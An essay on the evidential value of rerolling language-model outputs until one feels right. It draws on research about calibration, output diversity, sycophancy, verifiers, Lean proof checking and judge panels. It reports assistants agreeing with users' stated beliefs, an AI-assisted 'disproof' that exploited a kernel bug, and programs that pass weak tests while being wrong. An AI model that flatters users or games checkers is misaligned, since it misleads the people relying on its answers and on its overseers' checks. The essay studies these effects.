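On trivia, a base model is not an indifferent source, because the answers it gives more often are more likely to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. For base models, the share of draws in the largest group was close to the chance that its answer was right. Among questions where 70% of the draws agreed, for example, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. This held for several model families and sizes when the answers were a word or a sentence long. It did not hold when the model reasoned step by step first, or after the reinforcement learning that developers use to make assistants.

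By this standard, the model in the earlier example was overconfident, because it always leaned 90% one way but leaned towards the truth only three times out of four. With a well-calibrated base model, a historian could sample ten paragraphs and get a rough probability from how they split. A historian who rerolls until one feels right, without keeping count, loses that information.

A model can be well calibrated across many questions without its answer to each one depending on the facts of that case. Suppose the training text contains nothing about this harbour. A well-calibrated model would attribute the closure to a storm about as often as storms close harbours in general. Its percentages would be right over hundreds of harbours, even though its paragraphs about this one would be the same whatever had happened there. The premise that the model is an indifferent source is therefore most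 plausible for obscure or unsettled questions, where a curator is also least likely to notice a mistake.

### How assistant training narrows the outputs

Recent measurements support Kees and janus's complaint that further training narrows what a model produces. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with a public copy from each stage of training. They estimated that the 16 amounted to an average of about 3.4 distinct outputs for the base model and 1.8 for the finished assistants.

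By another measure, which compares meaning, the assistants kept only 34% to 38% of the base model's variety, though their wording stayed as varied as before or became more so. The version trained to reason before answering lost 78% of the variety on prompts about contested topics, one of its largest losses. Making it answer without reasoning did not restore the variety.

The narrowing has benefits. On story prompts, another model, used as a judge, picked the assistants' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

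*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Qwen3-14B, with ten answers to each of 200 questions. The base model's answers fell into 9.3 groups on average and the assistant's into 3.6. All ten answers were in one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the assistant. The grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so some of the base model's groups may differ only in wording.

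Assistant training may reveal this narrowness more than create it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including one that began "Time is a sandwich". When they asked the model for 100 metaphors about time, 48% called it a river and none called it a sandwich. The model picked up the sandwich metaphor only when the training data repeated it five to seven times. They also made base models converge without any fine-tuning, just by changing the prompt, so a curator who switches to a base model for variety may not get it.

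Low variety is an obstacle for a historian who suspects a strike. If an assistant blames a storm in 99% of its answers, ten draws have less than a 10% chance of including a paragraph that blames a strike, while a historian who suspects a storm will usually get a suitable paragraph on the first draw. Rerolling then does little to change the view in the text, which depends more on the developer's training than on the historian's taste.

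A curator could ask for the other view outright, but one-sided training can also make a model worse at giving it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned copies of three models, each to favour one side of everyday decisions where reasonable people differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The favoured side soon dominated the answers to neutral questions, including those on new topics. With more training, the models also became worse at following an instruction to answer from the other side. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view; they seldom refused. Further training on that recognition task restored much of the lost ability.

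These experiments trained models strongly toward a single value, which developers of commercial models do not usually do. Still, they show that a run of similar drafts can result from training and does not necessarily mean that the opposing view is weak.

### Agreement with the user

Assistants also tend to side with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at several stages of training in three small open models. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. The table gives the share of answers that matched the user's beliefs. The last column converts the shares into the average number of rerolls before the first matching answer, assuming every question has the average match rate.

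| Model | Base | After training on example answers | Final | Rerolls needed, base → final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 0.40 → 0.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% | 0.39 → 0.07 |

A model that split evenly would need one reroll on average. The final models need about one for every eleven to fourteen questions.

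The base models' 72% is consistent with their having no stake. In ordinary documents, people who state their beliefs usually go on to give opinions that match, so a model that predicts documents well will also produce opinions that match the stated beliefs.

Researchers often blame the rest on training with people's ratings. A developer who does this makes a curator's choices in advance, by raising the probability of the kinds of answer that raters like. Under the standard training objective, the odds of an agreeing answer against a disagreeing one are multiplied by

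exp(β × reward gap),

where the reward gap is how much higher the agreeing answer scores and β sets how hard the training pushes. Going from 72% agreement to 93.5% takes a factor of 5.6, which a modest gap can supply if β is large. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among the base model's highest-scoring ones. But Yang and colleagues found that training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Most of it was already there after the earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

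The evidence is more mixed for questions with right answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put a remark such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. The remark shifted every base model towards the suggested answer, and the shift was larger when the opinion came from a professor than from someone who is usually wrong. Base models mostly kept their answers when someone objected afterwards without giving a reason, but every further-trained version changed its answer more often than its base model did.

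Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend when the user argued with reasons and citations. The base models abandoned right answers more often than the final models did. The kind of objection may explain the difference, and base models are awkward to test in conversation. Either way, a historian who mentions a hunch in the prompt can expect it to affect even a base model.

If both historians state their hunches to an assistant that agrees 93.5% of the time, each will probably get a paragraph they like on the first draw. Neither will have discarded a draft, so counting discarded drafts won't reveal any selection. But if the assistant would have agreed just as often whatever closed the harbour, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the paragraph is no evidence for the hunch. Each historian selected the answer by stating the hunch in the prompt, and has to leave it out to get any evidence from the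 draw.

A sycophantic answer can still be informative. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, some after a chat with a model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chats to move these people further apart.

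Conlon and Schwardmann think that users got information from the advice and allowed for its slant. Their participants saw arguments on both sides, though more on one side than the other. A user who keeps only the agreeable paragraph loses the opposing arguments, which seem to have helped.

They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Users rated a version made more sycophantic as less useful. That result seems to conflict with *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people discussing personal conflicts rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. People may want more validation about a quarrel than about an investment.

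### Accepted text changes the later draws

A curator's choices affect later outputs because accepted text joins the prompt, as it did in janus's stories, whereas discarding one patient's result in a drug trial does not change how the next patient responds.

An urn can illustrate how this affects rerolling, though it is not a measurement of any model. The urn starts with one strike ball and one storm ball, regardless of what closed the harbour. The first historian draws balls, putting each one back, until a strike ball comes up. That draw represents an accepted passage, so the historian adds another strike ball before starting the next passage. Rejected drafts add no balls because they never enter the prompt.

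| Passage | Strike balls | Storm balls | Chance that a draw supports the strike | Average rerolls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.10 |

At passage n the chance is n/(n + 1), and the average number of rerolls is 1/n. Ten passages take 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 rerolls in total, compared with ten if the historian drew each passage from a fresh urn. The chance of needing no rerolls at all in the last five passages is

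6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 = 6/11,

or about 55%.

The historian can therefore no longer detect the problem from the number of drafts. A careful historian might notice that five passages in a row supported the strike at the first attempt, score each at 7/3 as in the earlier example, and arrive at 69 to 1 in favour of the strike. But the urn would have produced such a run just as often if a storm had closed the harbour, so the correct ratio is 1 to 1. The second historian, who added storm balls, would have seen a similar run in favour of the storm.

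Some drift would happen without a curator. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) models repeated risk scores for one defendant with Pólya's urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one strike ball and one storm ball, ten draws are equally likely to include any number of strike balls from none to ten. A text that develops this way often ends up leaning heavily towards the strike or the storm, and each is equally likely unless a curator chooses the direction.

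The urn's fractions also match a standard rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far).

If each accepted passage counts as a head, the probability of another head is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. A sensible predictor that took the accepted passages for the whole record would behave like the urn. The prompt shows the model the accepted passages, much as Savage showed his audience the red balls.

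Real models follow the coin rule only roughly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models often start with biased expectations but update on the flips in the prompt broadly as the rule requires. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 flips one at a time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models' predictions often moved too little and larger models' often moved too far.

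Earlier outputs can affect the next one much less when models make judgements instead of flipping coins. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, after a conversation in which 90% of the verdicts had gone the same way. This history shifted the next verdict by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. By comparison, five accepted passages in the urn raise the chance of support from 50% to 86%.

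But Temkit's earlier verdicts were about other items, whereas the passages of a story are about the same harbour. After two pages of dockers on a picket line, a storm would contradict the text, so the chance of another strike passage might jump close to 1 after a single acceptance. Longer arguments can also have large effects. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions on moral and safety questions shifted after ten rounds of debate with another model. The urn's pace is probably wrong for any given text, but its direction is realistic.

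Temkit advises people who use models as judges to start a new conversation for each item. The historian can similarly return to the original prompt, which contains none of the accepted passages, and draw again. In the urn, this lowers the chance of a strike paragraph from 10/11 back to 1/2.

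## Whether a feeling of rightness can serve as a test

A historian who goes back to the original prompt still has to decide which paragraph to keep, and will probably decide by feel. That feeling can be a test of the draft, and possibly a good one. For example, someone who has spent twenty years in port archives might reject a paragraph because it names a shipping line that did not exist yet, and stop at the first one without such a mistake. This conflicts with the second premise of the argument against rerolling, that what feels right is whatever agrees with the curator's existing view.

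Two rates describe any test of this sort, from a proof checker to a hunch. Let t be the share of correct drafts that it accepts, and f the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. If a share p of the model's drafts is correct, then the share of accepted drafts that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 20% of the drafts are correct, and the historian, judging by feel, accepts 90% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, the historian accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so 18 of the 42 accepted drafts, or 43%, are correct.

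The number of rerolls does not appear in the formula. Rerolling until a draft feels right amounts to picking one of those 42 at random, whether it takes one draw or thirty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a search limited to N draws ends with a correct draft. Here it is

(18/42) × (1 − 0.58ᴺ),

because the feeling rejects 58% of drafts. One draw succeeds 18% of the time, five draws 40%, and thirty draws 43%. After thirty draws the historian almost certainly has a paragraph, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

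The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that a draft is correct start at 1 to 4, and acceptance multiplies them by t/f = 3, the likelihood ratio of the feeling, to give 3 to 4. *Odds Law* (2026) extends this to a series of checks with independent errors, each of which multiplies the odds again. A check with a ratio below 1 is useful if its verdict is reversed, so a curator whose taste reliably favoured wrong drafts could improve by keeping the ones that felt wrong.

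### When the feeling only tracks agreement

If the feeling responds only to agreement with a view unrelated to the truth, correct and wrong drafts are equally likely to be kept. Then t equals f, and 20% of the kept drafts are correct, the same share as among all drafts.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this case. A small base model answered 512 school maths problems 32 times each, and 20.9% of its answers were right. Choosing among the 32 with a perfect verifier gave a right answer to 77.2% of the problems, which was every problem with at least one right answer among its 32. Taking the most common answer, with no verifier, gave 45.5%. Choosing with a verifier that checked only for proper format gave 21.3%, so format had almost no connection with being right. A curator who stops at the first well-written paragraph may also be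 selecting for a real property that has little connection with being right.

Most people's views are more accurate than that. Suppose a historian's hunches about harbours are right 60% of the time, and the historian always keeps a paragraph that agrees with the hunch. The kept paragraphs will be right 60% of the time, three times as often as the model's ordinary drafts. The selection has improved the text, but the historian has learned nothing, because the hunch was just as reliable before the model ran. The historian can learn something only if the feeling responds to details in the draft that the hunch had not already taken into account, such as the shipping line.

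### Easy questions and hard ones

So far every question has been equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that a curator has 100 easy questions, on which 80% of drafts are correct, and 100 hard ones, on which 5% are. As before, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted, one draw each | 78 | 33 | 111 |
| Correct among these | 72 | 4.5 | 76.5 (69%) |
| Accepted, rerolling until one feels right | 100 | 100 | 200 |
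| Correct among these | 92.3 | 13.6 | 105.9 (53%) |

Accepted answers are right 92% of the time on easy questions and 14% of the time on hard ones, with or without rerolling. The overall figure falls because hard questions make up a larger share of the accepted answers when the curator rerolls. Rerolling keeps all the hard questions, two thirds of which would drop out with one draw each because the answer didn't feel right. The curator gets 89 more answers, about 29 right and 60 wrong.

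*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing training data for models. In theory, the share of accepted answers that are wrong does not depend on how many samples the developer draws, but in practice, drawing many samples changes which problems end up in the data.

This makes the count of rejected drafts informative again, even for a curator who has no stake in the answer. If the curator does not know which questions are hard, the reliability of an accepted answer depends on when it came:

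| Draw at which an answer first feels right | Chance that it is correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 16% |

If it takes five draws to get an answer that feels right, the question is almost certainly hard. That answer may still feel just as right as one accepted on the first draw.

If a checker that accepts no wrong answers replaces the feeling, f is zero. One draw per question yields 76.5 answers and rerolling yields 200, and all of them are correct. The hard questions take about 22 draws each on average, which costs money but does no other harm.

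### Proof checkers

The closest thing to such a checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, implies that many optimisation problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than known methods do. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it.

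Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She texted him that the paper felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She found much of it unclear and the citations often irrelevant, and she called the central construction "some alien craziness". Someone choosing among proofs by feel could easily have discarded this one and rerolled for something more natural.

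Readers can trust a proof that Lean accepts without knowing how many attempts failed before it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces statistics on the number of problems attempted, and puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Those figures help readers judge how capable the model is, but they have no bearing on whether the theorems are true.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in its code, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all zero. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the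 paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper, on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary.

A committee of physicists faced the same problem with OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem announced. The formal statement was slightly too weak at first. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

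The kernel can also have bugs, and then f is not quite zero. This matters most when someone is searching for a proof of something false. Then p is zero, so any draft the checker accepts is wrong, and a long enough search will find one if the model can produce it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel and also passed a slightly outdated version of an independent checker through a second, unrelated bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the problem.

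Lean has since gained four more kernels for rechecking proofs, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. Mathematicians used it in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, its creator, Breitner (2026), says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

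### Weak checkers and repeated tries

Most verifiers are much worse than Lean. Programmers often use unit tests, which run code on a few inputs and check whether the results are right. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a model keeps rewriting a program until it passes. They took two sets of programming tasks that had both a short list of tests and a much longer one, used the short list as the verifier, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the long list.

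One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted every number to an integer. It passed the short list of tests, which contained only integers, but failed the long one.

Among the programs that passed, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. For many of these models, the share was so large that even with unlimited retries they could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The share of wrong programs also grew with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and the remaining tasks were mostly hard, as in the table of easy and hard questions.

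Whether to keep trying therefore depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer in the 200-question example earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. A single draw for each question scores 42 points, while rerolling until every question has an answer scores 12. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. These models are old now, but the arithmetic applies to any generator with an imperfect verifier.

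Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar measured f directly, as the share of wrong programs that pass the short tests, and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because a stronger model also writes far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, only about 3% are. A curator who learned to spot errors in GPT-3's prose by feel should expect to miss a larger share of a current model's errors.

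Iyengar also reports a result in favour of rerolling. A software agent fixed 32.5% of a set of bugs when it submitted its first attempt without a filter. When an AI verifier could reject that attempt and the agent got no second one, the figure fell to 25.1%. The verifier rejected good fixes along with bad ones, so a strict test is worth using only if rejected attempts can be rerolled.

### Asking more judges

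If one person's feeling is unreliable, a curator might ask several people, or several models, and keep only what most of them approve. Watts and Sokol tested such a procedure in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A model writes a response, a panel of n checkers votes on it, and if fewer than k approve, the model writes a new one.

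In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and the user then politely insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. A single checker, another copy of the model, approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3.5. With six checkers per response, 15.6% of 1,000 approved answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The paper says a response needed four approvals to pass, but its formula fits the results only if the threshold was three. With that threshold, the panel approves 95% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, a ratio of 8.9. In a second experiment, where a customer service bot had to keep a password secret, failures fell from 22% to 3.2%.

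The simpler of their two predictions, which treats all bad responses as equally likely to win approval, had put that last figure at 2.2%. But some bad responses are more convincing than others, and these are the ones that win approval. Watts and Sokol prove that stricter panels can make failures arbitrarily rare, but only if the response with the highest approval rate is a good one. They admit that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is enormous.

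Suppose a feeling of rightness is not a good test. Say that 20% of drafts are correct, and each judge approves them 80% of the time. One draft in a thousand is wrong but so persuasive that each judge approves it 95% of the time, and no judge approves any other wrong draft. With one judge, 0.6% of accepted drafts are wrong. If twenty judges must all agree, 13% are wrong, and with fifty judges 96% are. Correct drafts almost never satisfy all fifty judges, so unlimited rerolling under a very strict standard eventually leads to the most persuasive draft being accepted. The same could happen to a lone curator who holds out for a paragraph that feels perfect.

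In Iyengar's data, the value of extra votes from AI judges depended on the questions. Eight judges assessed answers to a set of competition maths problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine votes instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers by a factor of 1.03 and of wrong answers by 1.05, so the extra votes did not help. On a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Picking the single answer with the highest combined score did better than the judges on the maths (86–93% against about 81%) but worse than one judge on the science.

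*Odds Law* assumes that the errors of different checks are independent. A curator who rereads a paragraph in the morning and finds it still feels right has mostly repeated the first check. The same is true of a curator who asks a friend with the same opinions about strikes.

### Trained intuition

Some experts go by feel very well, which is a serious argument for doing so. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without consciously comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported, somewhat to their own surprise, that they largely agreed about intuition.

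Kahneman and Klein (2009) treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the person has learned from earlier ones. For this to work, the situation must contain cues that are regularly connected with what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, and so do experienced nurses who notice that a premature baby is becoming ill. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. Feeling sure is a poor guide to which group a person belongs to, because people in both groups feel sure.

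A person who has used Loom for a year has made thousands of choices and seen within seconds how the model continued from each. Models are regular enough for people to learn from this feedback, so that person may well be able to tell at a glance which branch will become incoherent two paragraphs later. A novelist with good editors also gets useful feedback about prose, though more slowly. Neither kind of practice teaches anyone why a harbour closed, since a branch that gets the cause wrong continues as smoothly as one that gets it right. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who have real skill at some of their tasks but not others, and who may not know which are which.

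They also retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between. A curator can also cause the outcome they predict. If they expect the dockers to return to the story and have already accepted three passages about dockers, those passages make the model more likely to bring the dockers back.

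The historian with twenty years in the archives has better grounds for trusting a feeling of rightness. Historians can check whether a ship is listed in a register, so their feeling for anachronisms can rest on real feedback. But they developed it by reading documents by people who mostly knew the port and made familiar kinds of mistakes. A model's mistakes can look different, as the plausible but invented references in Basbøll's essay did.

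Moshkovitz's experience shows how specific an expert's feeling can be. Aaronson writes that she never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many of her colleagues did, and she was right. Yet the paper that proved it bewildered her. Her sense of which conjectures are true, built up over years of work with theorems, did not help her judge a text unlike any she had read. One case proves little, particularly since the colleagues who doubted the conjecture were experts too.

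Speculative writing, such as an essay about the nature of minds or the distant future, meets the conditions least. Often nothing ever shows whether a passage was right. The feedback writers do get is readers' admiration, so practice trains a feeling for what readers will admire. The t and f of that feeling for truth could have any values, including equal ones. The second premise is therefore most plausible for this kind of text, though the feeling may track elegance or novelty as much as agreement.

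A curator can measure the two rates. A colleague mixes 50 correct and 50 wrong drafts on questions with known answers, and the curator marks the ones that feel right before seeing the key. If the curator marks 45 of the correct drafts and 15 of the wrong ones, t is about 0.9 and f about 0.3. Iyengar recommends a small labelled trial like this for automatic verifiers, repeated whenever the model changes. Fifty wrong drafts are enough to estimate f only to within about 13 percentage points either way, so if 20% of the model's drafts are correct, between 34% and 57% of the drafts the curator keeps would be correct. Speculative questions have no key, so the curator can take the test only on settled questions from the same field and has to assume that the feeling works as well on the open ones.

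## The objection that rerolling is a search for ideas and not a test of them

A curator who writes speculative essays may reply that nobody needs to measure the accuracy of a method for having ideas. On this view, a historian who rerolls until a strike paragraph appears is looking for something to think about, and the paragraph can be useful even if it is false. The curator may add that discarding the other drafts does no more harm than crossing out sentences in a notebook. A curator who replies this way rejects the fourth premise of the argument against rerolling, that the curator takes the kept text as support for their view.

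janus could fairly make it. In *Cyborgism*, janus describes using GPT mainly to explore the limits of janus's own thinking, and writes that "most of my applications of it intentionally leverage hallucination". Hallucination is the usual word for model output with no basis in fact. It is a nuisance to someone looking up a date, but janus wants to see where an unfamiliar idea leads, so janus puts the idea into a story, an instruction manual or an invented comment thread and has the model continue it. Kees and janus add that the makers of a mass-market product have to worry about its worst answers, whereas a researcher who needs one good idea can afford a great many bad ones.

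### Finding an idea and defending it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished searching for ideas from testing them. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach contrasted how a mathematician finds a theorem with how they present it to the public. He called the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification.

Karl Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, argued that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logic of science. A new idea is "not yet justified in any way", so a disreputable origin can't make it less justified. The scientist deduces predictions from it, preferring those that the current theory contradicts, and compares them with what happens. In the harbour example, the historian would look for records that should differ depending on whether a strike or a storm caused the closure.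 If the company's wage book shows the dockers on full pay that week, that is evidence against the strike explanation, however many drafts the historian threw away before thinking of it.

janus's hours with GPT-3 produced at least one idea of this testable kind. In 2020 janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By janus's account, the technique was not widely recognised until two years later. Anyone can test it by comparing a model's scores with and without the written reasoning, and the test works equally well if the idea came from a ghost story.

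The curated essay *Language Ex Machina* is harder to test. janus warns in the preface that not everything in it is true, and that some statements describe a similar fictional world or make sense only as poetry does. janus defends this by quoting the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's remark that the best route between two truths about real numbers often passes through imaginary ones.

Hadamard was right about mathematics, and a sixteenth-century example shows why the detour is safe there. Rafael Bombelli applied a formula for cubic equations to x³ = 15x + 4. The formula led him through the square root of −121, which mathematicians of the time barely understood, and gave the answer 4. Anyone can check that answer without the formula, because 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 are both 64. How Bombelli found the answer therefore doesn't affect whether it is correct. Most of *Language Ex Machina* gives the reader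 no such check.

Some philosophers recognise a stage between having an idea and assessing it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* calls pursuit. Norwood Hanson's account of how scientists arrive at hypotheses fits this stage well. On his account, a scientist finds surprising facts, notices that they would not be surprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. Critics objected that this is too permissive, since several rival hypotheses will usually explain the same facts, but Hanson's conclusion is only about what to work on next.

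Choosing a branch in Loom is mostly pursuit in this sense. Either a strike or a storm could explain a closed harbour, so both are worth developing. A historian who develops only the strike because it feels right has chosen what to work on and has made no mistake so far.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Psychologists make a related distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, complained that psychologists almost never commit themselves to an analysis before seeing the data. They proposed that researchers register their analyses in advance and call only those confirmatory, because the usual statistical tests are not valid for the rest. Researchers could still run any other analysis if they labelled it exploratory.

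Exploration is therefore allowed as long as its results are still labelled exploratory. The historian can treat the kept paragraph as a suggestion and write down what in the wage book would count against a strike before opening the book.

Some researchers dispute how psychologists distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that confining exploration to data analysis neglects the processes that created the data, so researchers may take the data as given when they should be debating their quality and relevance. This concern applies to a curator's drafts, which depend on the prompt and the passages the curator has already accepted. *Arrested Theory Development*, a paper in FORRT's *Confirmatory Research* reading list, calls the distinction misguided and holds that good theories are "hard to vary" while still explaining what they are supposed to explain.

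Rerolling is a quick way to check for that, but the historian has to read the model's storm paragraphs. If they account for the wage cuts and the idle ships as smoothly as the strike paragraphs do, the smoothness of the paragraph the historian kept is very little evidence that it is right.

When ideas are easy to generate and most of them are wrong, a test also has to be stricter. As with drafts that feel right, the share of passing ideas that are right depends on the share that were right to begin with. If a curator has 100 ideas, five of them right, and a test that passes 80% of right ideas and 5% of wrong ones, about four right ideas and nearly five wrong ones pass. Popper would not have described testing this way, because he denied that passing a test makes a theory even probable.

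### Judging an argument on its merits

A kept continuation often contains an argument as well as an idea. The curator's second defence is that if the argument is good, it should not matter who or what produced it, or how many worse ones came first.

Yudkowsky defended a principle of this kind in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a teenage delinquent. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, it makes sense to believe Barry and doubt Charles. But if both then give equally good technical arguments in full, and the references check out, Barry's advantage almost disappears. His reputation mattered mainly as a sign that good arguments existed, and the listener now has the arguments.

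The technical name for this is screening off. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night adds nothing. In the same way,

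P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument).

Zack M. Davis applied the principle to language models in *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant* (2025). Davis had written a post that measured the size of a continuous function on the real line by its largest absolute value and assumed this was always finite. A commenter pointed out that some continuous functions grow without limit. Davis argues that the correction would have been worth exactly as much if a language model had written it, or if a program printing random characters had happened to produce it. By the same reasoning, it would have been worth as much if someone had rerolled forty times to get it.

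That is right for this correction, because a reader who thinks of x² can see at once that it is sound. But Davis adds that the text screens off its author only if the reader knows how good the text is. A reader who is unsure has to rely on what they know about the source, which is why no blog owner would publish the output of a program that generates random characters without reading it first.

Yudkowsky's principle has similar limits. The listener must know enough to follow the argument, or it is just impressive noise. Good authorities are also more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and hearing the evidence they did consider does not remove that advantage. This is the greatest weakness of a curated text, because the curator may have seen the evidence on the other side and rerolled until it was gone.

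### Five arguments on each side

The pseudonymous writer TsviBT replied to this line of thought in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text still matters once a reader has the text, because how the reader should take it depends on the process that produced it. TsviBT supports this with a line about a coin from Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*

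The coin lands on one side two times in three, and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Yudkowsky tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, but the answer also depends on how he chose which tosses to report:

| How the speaker chooses what to report | Likelihood ratio for a coin that favours heads | Probability that it does |
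| --- | --- | --- |
| Always reports tosses 4, 6 and 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
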